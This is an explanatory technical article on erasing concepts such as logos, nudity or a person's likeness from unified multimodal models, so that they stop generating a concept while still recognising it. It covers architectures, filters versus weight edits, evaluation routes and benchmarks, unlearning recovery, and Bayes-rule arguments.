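# Erasing Concepts from Models That Both Recognise and Generate Images

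## What unified models are and what erasing a concept from them means

A unified model is an AI model that can both take in and produce text and images. The same model can answer a question about a photograph and then draw a new picture from a written request. Until recently, developers mostly built separate models for these two jobs. Vision-language models take in an image and answer in text, while text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture. Unified models use one large transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, for most or all of both jobs. The idea became widely known in March 2025, when OpenAI opened GPT-4o's image generation to the public. Open models that anyone can download and alter, such as DeepSeek's Janus-Pro and ByteDance's BAGEL, came out the same year.

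Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen thing, such as nudity, a company's logo or a painter's style. Researchers developed it for text-to-image models, which only generate images. A unified model can also recognise the thing, meaning that it can name it or otherwise answer in text about an image that shows it. Whether the model can stop generating the thing and still recognise it depends partly on how much of the network the two abilities share, which varies considerably between designs.

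### One picture and one prompt

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the larger version of Janus-Pro around a language model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a Coca-Cola can and asks what drink it is. The software resizes the photograph to fit 384 by 384 pixels, and an image encoder called SigLIP turns it into a list of vectors that represent what the picture shows rather than its exact pixels. A small network, the adaptor, converts those vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the question as one sequence and generates its answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as an ordinary chatbot does.

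Now the user types "a can of Coca-Cola on a beach". The words go into the same language model, but the output is in another vocabulary, of 16,384 image tokens. Each image token is a code that stands for a small patch of a picture. An extra output layer, the image head, gives every code a probability of being the first patch; the software picks one, feeds it back in, and asks for the next. Each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a whole picture takes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, and a decoder turns the finished list into pixels. This is autoregressive generation. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, write it as a product of predictions:

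$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{c}) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, \mathbf{c})$$

Here **c** is the prompt, $x_k$ is the image token at position *k*, and *N* is the number of tokens. The logo is spread across many tokens, and the model predicts each one from the prompt and the tokens before it.

Other unified models generate images by diffusion. A diffusion network starts from random noise and removes it in steps, over the whole image at once, while a signal computed from the prompt steers every step. *BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant called flow matching. Training mixes a clean image representation $X_1$ with noise $X_0$ in a random proportion *t*, so that $X_t = tX_1 + (1-t)X_0$, and the network learns to predict $X_1 - X_0$, the direction from noise to image. In BLIP3-o, the steering signal comes from the backbone, the large transformer that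 both recognition and generation pass through. A unified model's backbone is usually a pretrained language model. A separate diffusion network attached to a backbone in this way is called a diffusion head.

### Four designs

Chameleon, from Meta, shares the most between recognition and generation. According to *Janus* (2024), the paper on Janus-Pro's predecessor, a single tokenizer encodes its images for both jobs. An incoming photograph becomes the same kind of tokens that the model produces when it generates an image, and one transformer processes them together with the text. Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Twins* that language models also read and write in one token space. Almost every weight used for recognition is also used for generation; only the decoder that turns tokens into pixels is separate. Meta published Chameleon's weights without the image output. Liquid, a later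 model on which Shakibania and colleagues tested erasure, keeps this layout but starts from a pretrained language model and adds image tokens to its vocabulary.

Using one encoder for both jobs is a problem because they need different information. Naming a can requires the meaning of the picture, while redrawing it requires texture, edges and colour. Janus-Pro therefore uses SigLIP for reading images and a separate tokenizer for drawing them, each with its own adaptor, and has separate output heads for text and image tokens. Both jobs still share the whole language model in between. In the first stage of training, Chen, Wu and colleagues held the language model's weights fixed and trained only the adaptors and the image head, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by category. The model could already draw reasonable images from category names after this stage, so a fair amount of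 drawing can depend on small parts outside the language model, at least for common objects. In the second stage, though, they trained the language model on both jobs at once.

BAGEL, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), splits the backbone itself into two "experts" of equal size, made by copying all the trainable weights of a language model. The model has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active for any one token. The understanding expert processes text and the vectors from the reading encoder. The generation expert processes only the drawing-side tokens, which come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and can expand it again. At every layer, self-attention runs over the tokens of both experts together, so that each token can collect information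 from the others.

BAGEL uses both its understanding expert and its generation expert to draw an image. Because a prompt is text, the understanding expert processes the words "Coca-Cola" even when the task is to draw, and the generation expert accesses them only through self-attention. The same weights in the understanding expert also process a photograph when somebody asks what it shows.

Deng and colleagues chose the split after comparing designs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Duplicating the whole transformer gave a lower training error than sharing one or duplicating only part of each layer, and the gap was widest for image generation. They suggest that the two objectives may push the weights towards different values. This is some evidence that the objectives compete during training, though only at one small scale. It doesn't show whether one ability can be removed from a finished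 model while the other is kept.

The remaining design joins a language model to a diffusion head. *Ovis-U1 Technical Report* (Ovis Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a model with 3.6 billion parameters, of which 1.7 billion belong to the language model and about 1.2 billion are used only to generate images. The team trained the language model on reading tasks, then froze it along with the image encoder and its adapter, and trained only the image-generating parts. Chen, Xu and colleagues likewise froze BLIP3-o's backbone while training its diffusion part. *OmniGen2* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ready-made vision-language model as its backbone and keeps it frozen for most of the training. When the backbone outputs a special marker token, the software passes the vectors the backbone has computed for the text to a separate diffusion transformer, which generates the image.

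These three models never use the diffusion head for recognition, but they do use the backbone for generation, including what it learned from text and from reading images. BLIP3-o, for example, can respond to the prompt "An animal with a long nose" without anyone first rewriting it to name the elephant. How much of the backbone's knowledge reaches the diffusion head depends on the connection between them. Deng and colleagues object that such designs usually compress the language model's context into a small number of vectors and risk losing information. Wu and colleagues had the same concern about fixed-length connections, so they pass on a vector for every text token, however long the prompt.

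The following table shows which parts each design uses to answer a question about a picture and which it uses to generate a picture from a text prompt.

| Model | Used for both | Recognition only | Generation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Vocabulary and transformer | Image tokenizer's encoding step | Decoder from tokens to pixels |
| Janus-Pro | Language model | SigLIP encoder, its adaptor, text head | Image-token adaptor, image head, decoder |
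| BAGEL | Understanding expert | Reading encoder | Generation expert, VAE |
| Ovis-U1, BLIP3-o, OmniGen2 | Language model | Reading encoder, text output | Diffusion head and its connecting parts |

*G2TR* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many recent open unified models use separate encoders. Gong and colleagues note that, as a result, such a model cannot directly read an image it has just generated. It has to convert the image to pixels and pass them through the reading encoder, as it would with an image from outside.

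### What is known about GPT-4o

The architectures of the most widely used systems are partly secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model trained end to end, with the same neural network processing all text, sound and image inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), released when image generation launched, describes image generation as autoregressive, unlike the diffusion models of the earlier DALL·E series. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), reports that the company trained on the joint distribution of online images and text, and that the model can link its knowledge between the two.

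OpenAI did not explain how GPT-4o gets from tokens to pixels, but a sample image in the announcement, generated by the model, contains a hint. It shows a whiteboard with a chain drawn from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in GPT-4o's images. They trained a classifier to tell the output of autoregressive decoders from that of diffusion decoders, and it consistently put GPT-4o's images in the diffusion class. They therefore propose an autoregressive transformer with a diffusion head, but label the complete layout speculation. They are right to be cautious, because a two-way classifier has to pick one of its two classes even if neither is correct, and they suspect that OpenAI enlarges the images in a later step that leaves its own traces.

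OpenAI has not cleared this up for its newer models. When ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, the company declined to say whether it used a diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid approach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers training data and safety but not architecture. The 2025 addendum also describes a chat model that calls image generation as a tool, which further complicates the question. Outsiders cannot tell how many weights ChatGPT uses for both reading and drawing images, or whether the two still share any. Results from open models apply to OpenAI's only as far as the architectures are similar, and nobody outside the company can check that.

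### What erasure changes, and what filters leave in place

Concept erasure in the strict sense alters a trained model's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a set of features that yields similar outputs under a given meaning, and they note that in theory countless words and phrases correspond to it. When they applied an older erasure method to Janus-Pro and targeted the word "nudity", prompts with the word "naked" still produced nude images. They judge erasure by completeness, meaning that no related prompt brings the concept back, and utility, meaning that the model still generates everything else well.

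Commercial services mostly control images by means other than erasure. Prompt filters check the request before the model generates an image, and output filters check the image before the user sees it. Refusal training teaches the chat model to decline certain requests. At the 2025 launch, OpenAI added a refusal for images in the style of a living artist. It did so because the model could imitate some artists when a prompt named them, and the refusal did not remove that ability.

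Figures from OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 illustrate the difference. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to elicit forbidden images and collected 3,112 pictures from the model's standard mode. An automated grader judged that 685 of them, or 22 per cent, broke the rules. The prompt filter would have caught 529 of the 685 and the image filter 598. Together they would have caught 658, or 96 per cent, which is good protection for users, but the model had still generated all 685.

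Refusal training comes closer to erasure because it also changes the model's weights. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn forbidden requests into harmless ones, and the share of rule-breaking pictures fell to 6.7 per cent. This training changes which requests lead to a forbidden picture, but it does not necessarily remove the model's ability to draw one, and a request in unfamiliar wording may still get through.

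The distinction matters more with open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters. They can also leave out steering methods, which push each image away from a concept during generation without changing the weights. Shakibania and colleagues consider erasure much harder to get around than steering, and they cite the image model FLUX.2 as a release that already reflects this. Another option is to filter the data before training, but Fan and colleagues object that retraining on cleaned data is expensive and cannot fundamentally keep a concept from reappearing.

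Generation-only erasure is the narrower goal of making a unified model unable to draw a concept that it still recognises.

### Why Stable Diffusion was a simpler case

Most erasure research has focused on Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model made of separable parts. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a frozen text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The encoder is usually CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. An image network called a U-Net then removes noise step by step, taking in the prompt's vectors at each step through cross-attention, a set of connections used only for this purpose. A VAE decoder then produces the pixels.

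Such a system doesn't answer questions, so removing Van Gogh's style from it could damage only the other pictures it generates, whether the change was made to the U-Net, the cross-attention, or the text encoder. Altering the text encoder even seems the better choice, since Fan and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by other researchers it removed concepts more effectively than altering the U-Net.

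In a unified model, the same backbone interprets prompts and answers questions. In Janus-Pro, the edit that worked best on Stable Diffusion would therefore change weights that recognition depends on. Fan and colleagues describe two more differences. An autoregressive model generates an image patch by patch, so a method designed to adjust the whole image at once does not fit it. A language model's representations also tie a concept to its synonyms and related ideas much more closely than CLIP's do, which makes the concept harder to remove cleanly.

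### Four routes to one concept

"The model knows the Coca-Cola logo" can mean several things, and an edit may remove one of them and miss the rest. It helps to separate the access routes, the ways in which a user can reach a concept in a model:

- Name to image: the user types "a can of Coca-Cola" and gets a picture with the logo on it.
- Image to name: the user uploads a photograph of the can, asks for the brand, and gets the answer "Coca-Cola".
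- Name to description: the user asks what the logo looks like and reads that it is flowing white script on red. No image is involved.
- Image to image: the user uploads the photograph and asks for the same can on a beach. Nobody has to name the brand.

Generation-only erasure has to close the route from name to image and leave the route from image to name open. Closing the other two routes is optional, but they are hard to ignore. If the model can still describe the logo, a user can paste that description into a prompt, and the elephant example from BLIP3-o suggests that a unified model may generate something from its description without being given the name.

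In some designs, the image-to-image route partly bypasses the backbone. OmniGen2 sends fine visual detail from an uploaded picture through a VAE directly to the diffusion transformer, and Ovis-U1 has a similar path. BAGEL encodes an uploaded picture with both of its encoders. Breaking the link between the words "Coca-Cola" and drawing the logo might leave all three models able to copy the logo from a photograph.

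Companies already treat the routes differently in their policies. When GPT-4o's image generation launched, OpenAI allowed users to generate photorealistic pictures of children from a text prompt, subject to its other rules, but not to edit uploaded ones.

### Who wants which routes closed

Content moderators, and anyone else who uses a model as a filter, need a model that recognises gore but does not generate it. The monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, is a multimodal model that checks every input and output image. If a developer wanted a unified model to check its own images, erasing recognition along with generation would disable that check. A moderator also has reason to keep the route from name to description, because a decision to take something down often needs an explanation in words. The moderator therefore needs to close only the two routes that end in an image.

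Trademark owners and artists are in a similar position. A company may object to a model putting its logo on invented products, but not to the model telling a blind user which can is on the shelf. An illustrator may not want imitations but be happy for the model to attribute the originals correctly. The illustrator would care about uploaded images as much as text prompts, though, because a user who cannot ask for the style by name can upload a sample of it.

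Someone who asks for privacy may want a model to lose its ability to draw them, recognise them and describe them from their name. If the model can no longer draw a private person but can still name them from a stranger's snapshot, it has kept the ability they probably fear most. Descriptions matter too, because they can reveal facts about the person without any picture. Public figures are a case in between. OpenAI lets them opt out of being depicted by its model, but that covers only drawing, and a newspaper reader might reasonably still expect the model to identify them in a news photo.

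A filter that enforces a privacy opt-out has to recognise the person by name or face, so the system must keep information the person wanted removed. Erasing the person from the model's weights does not require this. A private person may therefore want the model to lose the ability to recognise them as well as to draw them, though the same outcome would be a failure for the moderator.

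## How to test whether a concept is still recognised but no longer drawn

People want different access routes closed, so a test needs to report each one separately. Erasure research has rarely done this, because text-to-image models have no recognition to measure. Fan and colleagues evaluate Janus-Pro on completeness and utility, but both criteria still concern only the images it generates.

### Measuring each route before and after

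For generation-only erasure, testers need to measure every route before and after the edit, on the erased concept, its near neighbours and unrelated concepts. Much of the unintended damage occurs in the near neighbours. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, erasing "cat", for example, and then asking for a tiger or a cheetah. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the requested neighbour in 85 per cent of the images. After four of the methods, the figure was between 64 and 66 per cent. The fifth method, UCE, kept it at 83 per cent, but the classifier still found the erased object in 42 per cent of images.

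Suppose researchers want to erase the Coca-Cola logo from a unified model. To test whether the edited model still draws the logo, they request it in many wordings and count the images that show it. To test whether the model still recognises the logo, they show it photographs not used in the erasure and ask an open question such as "What brand is this?" Some photographs should hide most of the lettering, because a model that can read might name the brand without recognising the logo. Others should show rival brands' cans, in case the edited model now calls every red can Coca-Cola. The researchers can also grade the model's written descriptions against a list of the logo's features, and test copying by uploading a photograph of a can and asking for an image of the same can somewhere else.

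The figures in this table are invented. They show the percentage of successful attempts before and after an imaginary erasure.

| Route | Coca-Cola logo (erased) | Pepsi, Fanta, Dr Pepper (near neighbours) | Bicycle, lighthouse, running shoe (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to image | 90 → 2 | 86 → 64 | 91 → 90 |
| The same route, with a description in place of the name | 70 → 31 | 62 → 48 | 84 → 83 |
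| Image to name | 95 → 20 | 93 → 78 | 96 → 95 |
| Name to description | 97 → 94 | 95 → 94 | 98 → 98 |
| Image to image | 88 → 85 | 87 → 85 | 90 → 90 |

The imaginary method almost stops the model from drawing the logo when asked for it by name. It also destroys most of the model's ability to recognise the logo, which generation-only erasure was supposed to preserve, so a moderator couldn't use this model. An artist or trademark owner might object instead that the model can still copy the logo from a photograph (last row).

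### What the usual scores would show

Here are the scores that a paper might report for the same imaginary model, again with invented figures.

| Measure | Before | After | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection rate | 90% | 2% | Lower |
| FID | 24.1 | 24.4 | Lower |
| CLIP score | 31.5 | 31.2 | Higher |
| GenEval | 0.79 | 0.78 | Higher |
| POPE accuracy | 87% | 86% | Higher |

The five measures cover much less than the route-by-route test, although these results look excellent and the last line seems to confirm that recognition has survived.

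The concept detection rate is the share of generated images in which a classifier finds the erased concept. A broken model can do very well on this measure. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that the SAeUron method reached a perfect erasure score on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the average CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07. This drop means the model also lost much of its ability to draw what users asked for.

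FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features. If the real images' features have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated images' features have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

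The first term compares the average features of the two collections, and the second compares how those features vary. FID does not take the prompts into account, so a model can draw the wrong things realistically and still get a good FID. In *EMMA*, a benchmark for concept erasure, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) used a method called ESD to erase artists' styles. FID improved from 111 to 86, but the share of images that showed other requested styles fell from 67.5 to 31.3 per cent. FID may have improved because the reference images were everyday photographs, and a picture that has lost its painterly style looks more like a photograph.

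The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt. The CLIP network converts both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. Evaluators usually average the score over many ordinary prompts, which can hide the loss of a few neighbouring concepts. The score is also weak on details such as the number and positions of objects.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a more specific test, with 553 prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. An object detector checks whether the requested objects are present, in the right number and place, and a CLIP model checks their colours. An image passes only if everything is correct. The objects come from the 80 categories of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes. These include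 bottles and cups but no brands or artists, so a model could lose the ability to draw any soft-drink logo without lowering its GenEval score.

Only POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, tests recognition. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced it to catch models that report objects that are not in a picture. The model answers yes or no to questions that follow one template, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes three sets of 3,000 questions about COCO objects, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. The sets differ in how they choose the absent objects: at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear with those in the picture. In the third set, for example, a question about a kitchen scene might be about a refrigerator that isn't there.

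Shakibania and colleagues used POPE to check unified models after erasure. It can reveal general damage to recognition, but it barely tests recognition of the erased concept. A question about a bottle does not test whether the model can recognise the brand on it. Even if the erased concept is a COCO object such as a dog, only about 38 of the 3,000 questions would concern it if the 80 categories came up equally often. Getting all 38 wrong would lower accuracy by little more than one percentage point. The questions also supply the object's name, so a model can pass without being able to produce the name, and random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

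### Whether the model could draw the concept before

Unedited models already fail to draw many concepts, so testing only the edited model counts those failures as erasure. On the concepts in *Robust Concept Erasure*, the average erasure score was 14 per cent for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 31 per cent for the unedited Stable Diffusion 3. Logos are harder to draw. Wei and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed to show the requested logo in 57 per cent of images even when the prompt named the brand.

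Judging an erasure method without comparing it to the untouched model can reverse the conclusion. In one set of tests with long descriptions of logos, a method called CA got an apparently strong erasure score of 82.4 per cent. The untouched model scored 84.2 per cent, so the edited model had drawn the logos slightly more often than the original.

Even without erasure, unified models can often name something they cannot draw, or draw something they cannot name. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) measured this with a benchmark called XTC-Bench. They listed the objects, attributes and relations in 2,000 photographs, more than 31,000 facts in all. They turned each photograph's list into a drawing prompt and a set of questions about the photograph, then compared what the model drew with what it answered, fact by fact. BAGEL could answer questions about viewpoints and spatial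 relations that it failed to draw. OmniGen, the predecessor of OmniGen2, drew some details that it did not recognise. Good results on either task only weakly predicted agreement between the two. A related benchmark, GapEval, measures how large the gap between the two abilities is rather than agreement on individual facts.

*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful safeguard to this kind of comparison by giving a score of zero when a model's answer and drawing agree but are both wrong. For example, a model might count six people in a photograph of five and then draw six.

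Consistency benchmarks show why testers need a baseline, but their combined scores are unsuitable for judging generation-only erasure. If a logo is successfully erased, for example, the model still recognises it but no longer draws it, and these benchmarks count that as an inconsistency. Testers therefore have to score recognition and generation separately.

A simple precaution is to test only concepts that the original model can both draw and name. Wei and colleagues left out celebrities whom Stable Diffusion could not draw reliably, and Amara and colleagues also removed concepts that models struggled to render. For a unified model, testers would also need to check that the model could recognise each concept before erasure, since otherwise there would be no recognition to preserve. This selection favours familiar concepts, so the results may not carry over to obscure ones.

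### Descriptions in place of names

Wei and colleagues included 206 concepts in EMMA, covering objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and unsafe content. Some prompts name the concept, while others use synonyms or short or long descriptions that avoid the name. One long description of a dog mentions a loyal companion wagging its tail, eager for a walk. To check that the descriptions were clear, Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match each of 94 descriptions to one of five concepts. The speakers chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

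The researchers tested five erasure methods on versions of Stable Diffusion. The table below gives their results for MACE, which was the best at erasing objects by name. I converted their erasure scores into concept detection rates, so lower figures mean stronger erasure.

| Prompt | Untouched model | After MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Object, by name | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Object, by long description | 76.8% | 29.5% |
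| Logo, by name | 42.7% | 10.2% |
| Logo, by short description | 20.0% | 13.1% |

After erasure with MACE, the model almost never drew an object when the prompt named it, but still drew it in nearly three out of ten images when the prompt gave a long description. For logos, MACE cut successful drawings by about three quarters when the prompt used the name, but by only about a third when it used a short description. Erasure seemed to work better against descriptions of celebrities, but the original model rarely drew the right person from a description either, so that result is weak evidence about erasure.

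These are all text-to-image models. Testing with descriptions matters even more for unified models, whose backbones tie a concept more closely to related words.

### Errors of automatic judges

Tens of thousands of images are too many to inspect by hand, so most of these measures use another model as a judge. If that model fails to detect a logo, the measure wrongly counts the image as a successful erasure.

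Judges that are accurate on ordinary images can also be less accurate on images from edited models. Wei and colleagues labelled a sample by hand and scored how closely three classifiers' labels matched their own, where 1 means complete agreement. The classifier they chose for objects scored 0.97 on images from untouched Stable Diffusion, but between 0.65 and 0.70 on images from three edited models. The captioning model ShareGPT4V fell from 1.00 to below 0.40. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, because the untouched model received only names while the edited models also received descriptions.

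GenEval's detector is also dated. In the original study it agreed with human annotators on 83 per cent of images, close to the 88 per cent agreement between pairs of annotators, though clip art and overlapping objects confused it. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GenEval 2* that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as image models change. In *EPIC* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and classed 190 of them as correct. GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes, and it did not review the images GenEval had passed.

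Newer vision-language models are better judges, but how they are questioned matters. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), an automatic procedure agreed with the majority of human annotators on 95.3 per cent of 365 questions. For 117 questions that required the judge to find specific evidence in the picture, agreement was 68.4 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly, without the step of finding that evidence.

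Testers should use the same judge before and after the edit and check a sample of the edited model's images by hand. They should not use the edited model as the judge, because if it can no longer recognise an erased concept, such as a logo, it will classify the logo as absent even from images that contain it. If the logo appears in none of 100 independent images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

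### Output that has stopped and knowledge that has gone

An edit can stop a model from outputting a concept without removing its knowledge of that concept. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied this in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. Their main experiment used a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. They applied seven unlearning methods to make the network forget the aeroplane class. For comparison, they trained ten networks without the 5,000 aeroplane photographs, each from a different random seed.

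Six of the seven methods cut accuracy on aeroplanes from almost 99 per cent to zero or nearly zero. The researchers then froze each network's inner layers and trained a new final layer with the correct labels for all ten classes. If the inner layers still separated aeroplanes from the other classes, the new layer could identify them again. In another test, they retrained the networks on five aeroplane photographs and counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, before accuracy on aeroplanes reached 90 per cent.

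| Network | Accuracy on aeroplanes | Accuracy with a new final layer | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | Not applicable |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 44–48, in 7 of 10 networks |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 25–35, in 3 of 3 runs |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 15–16, in 2 of 3 runs |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | Never, in 3 runs |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 4–5, in 3 of 3 runs |

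Even the retrained networks reached 45 per cent with a new final layer, because features learned from other classes help to pick out aeroplanes. Recovery alone therefore doesn't prove that a network kept its old knowledge. SSD and POUR-D recovered more than the retrained networks and relearned faster, which is good evidence that some of that knowledge remained. The results for the other two methods are harder to interpret. Amnesiac left aeroplanes easy to separate but never relearned them in the time allowed, while SCRUB relearned them very quickly but lost all its accuracy on the other classes in the process.

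A short proof in the same paper explains why outputs cannot settle the matter. Let $h$ be the network's internal representation of an image and $W$ the weights of its final layer, so that the output is $Wh$. If there is a nonzero vector $z$ for which $Wz=0$, then

$$W(h+z)=Wh+Wz=Wh$$

Two networks can give identical answers even if only one of them produces an internal signal, $z$, for every photograph of an aeroplane. A new final layer could read that signal.

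Generation-only erasure needs a different comparison, because the model must keep some knowledge of the logo to recognise it. The right reference would be a unified model that learned to recognise Coca-Cola cans but was never trained to draw them. Retraining a unified model this way is rarely feasible, because these models have billions of parameters and train on enormous datasets that outsiders often cannot obtain. Yong and colleagues, by contrast, needed less than one GPU-hour for all ten of their reference networks. They also point out that a concept may not correspond to a definite set of training examples. Somebody would have to find every picture with a Coca-Cola can in the background and decide what to do with pictures of similar red cans.

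If the unwanted data entered only at a late stage of training, they suggest a reference that takes less compute to produce, made by going back to the earlier checkpoint and repeating that stage without the data. This might suit a design such as BLIP3-o, where developers train the diffusion part on a frozen backbone. The developers would still have to identify the relevant images.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta, describes models close to the right reference on a toy problem. The researchers trained unified models on computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes. In one set of experiments, they removed a concept, such as the colour yellow, from the drawing examples but kept it in the captions and questions used for recognition. They compared these models with others trained with the concept in both kinds of data or in neither. Learning to recognise a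 concept did not help the models draw it at all when it was a colour or shape, but helped somewhat when it was a size, spatial relation or number of objects.

The researchers then trained the models on data that included the missing colours and shapes. Models that already recognised a colour learned to draw it no faster than models that had never seen it, though recognising a shape helped slightly. This suggests a test for erasure. If an edited model relearns to draw a colour much faster than a model that only ever learned to recognise it, the edit probably left some drawing knowledge behind. The Meta study was about training rather than erasure, so it did not make this comparison. Its coloured blocks are also much simpler than logos or faces.

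## Theoretical arguments for and against separating recognition from generation

In theory, a model that recognises Coca-Cola cans and can still generate ordinary pictures has what it needs to generate a picture of a Coca-Cola can on request. This objection to erasing a concept only from generation follows from Bayes' rule, and it applies whichever weights an editor changes. The other theoretical questions are whether a change aimed at generation must also disturb recognition, and whether an editor can avoid that by changing only the parts of the model that generate images.

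### Bayes' rule

For an image $x$ and a concept $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(c)} \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The left-hand side describes the images a model should draw when someone asks for the concept. On the right, $p(c \mid x)$ is the recogniser's probability that an image shows the concept, and $p(x)$ is the probability that the model produces that image when nobody has asked for the concept. $p(c)$ is the same for every image, so it can be ignored.

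Generation-only erasure deliberately keeps $p(c \mid x)$. If the model also still draws the logo occasionally, perhaps on a can in a picnic scene, its probability of generating images that contain the logo isn't zero either. Together, these two factors still determine what a picture of the logo looks like.

Suppose the logo appears in 0.5 per cent of ordinary outputs, and the recogniser catches 90 per cent of true cases but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other images. Out of 10,000 outputs, 50 show the logo and the recogniser flags 45 of them. It also flags about 100 of the remaining 9,950. About 31 per cent of the flagged images show the logo, compared with 0.5 per cent of all images. This share depends mostly on the false alarm rate, and would rise to 82 per cent if the recogniser wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the other images. The argument therefore gets stronger as an erasure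 method gets better at preserving recognition.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, showed that the rule works in practice as well as on paper. They took a diffusion model trained without labels and steered it with a separate classifier. For a partly denoised image $x_t$, the rule becomes

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

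Each term is a direction in which to change the pixels. The first makes the image more plausible and the second makes it look more like the concept. On ImageNet, the classifier improved the model's FID from 26.2 to 12.0, most of the way to the 10.9 scored by a model trained with the class labels. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the same factorisation for sequences of discrete tokens, although applying it to a whole sequence rather than a single token requires additional techniques.

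These results are weaker evidence against erasure than they seem. The unlabelled model had seen every ImageNet class in training, so its $p(x)$ included all of them. The classifier had also been trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022) note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a ready-made classifier generally cannot replace one trained this way. A unified model normally learns to recognise finished pictures. Even the classifier trained on noisy images was sometimes wrong. At normal strength, it gave the intended class a probability of about 50 per cent for images that did not look like that class to a human. Dhariwal and Nichol had to amplify its signal tenfold to get the better result.

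The main reply to the Bayes argument is that erasure can reduce $p(x)$ too. If the logo appeared in 0.005 per cent of ordinary outputs instead of 0.5 per cent, fewer than one flagged image in 200 would show it. If it never appeared, even a perfect recogniser could not select an image of it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure method. Some steer the model away from a concept when a prompt asks for it, and may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Others make the concept unlikely under any circumstances.

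Common definitions of erasure require only the weaker result. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) requires the probability of an unwanted image to stay below a small limit $\delta$, but only for prompts about the target concept. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes that its erasure loss does not constrain the model on prompts that don't request the concept, so it adds a second loss that keeps the edited model close to the original on a set of anchor prompts. If an anchor prompt asked for a picnic and the original model sometimes included a Coca-Cola can, this second loss would encourage the edited model to keep doing so.

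Removing the logo even from images whose prompts don't ask for it would change pictures of picnics, shop fronts and football stadiums. A trademark owner might want this. Lu and colleagues expect such thorough removal to resist attacks better but also to affect more neighbouring concepts.

Bayes' rule can also prove only so much about a neural network, because it applies to probabilities that come from a single joint distribution. A unified model learns to answer questions and to draw as separate prediction tasks, and nothing forces the results to agree. Ho and Salimans similarly warn that a classifier derived by Bayes' rule from an imperfect generator can be inconsistent, in which case the theoretical guarantees no longer hold. A model could therefore recognise the logo perfectly and never draw it on request. The Bayes argument shows only that the knowledge for drawing the logo may still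 be recoverable by combining the model's abilities to recognise and to draw.

### Interference in shared weights

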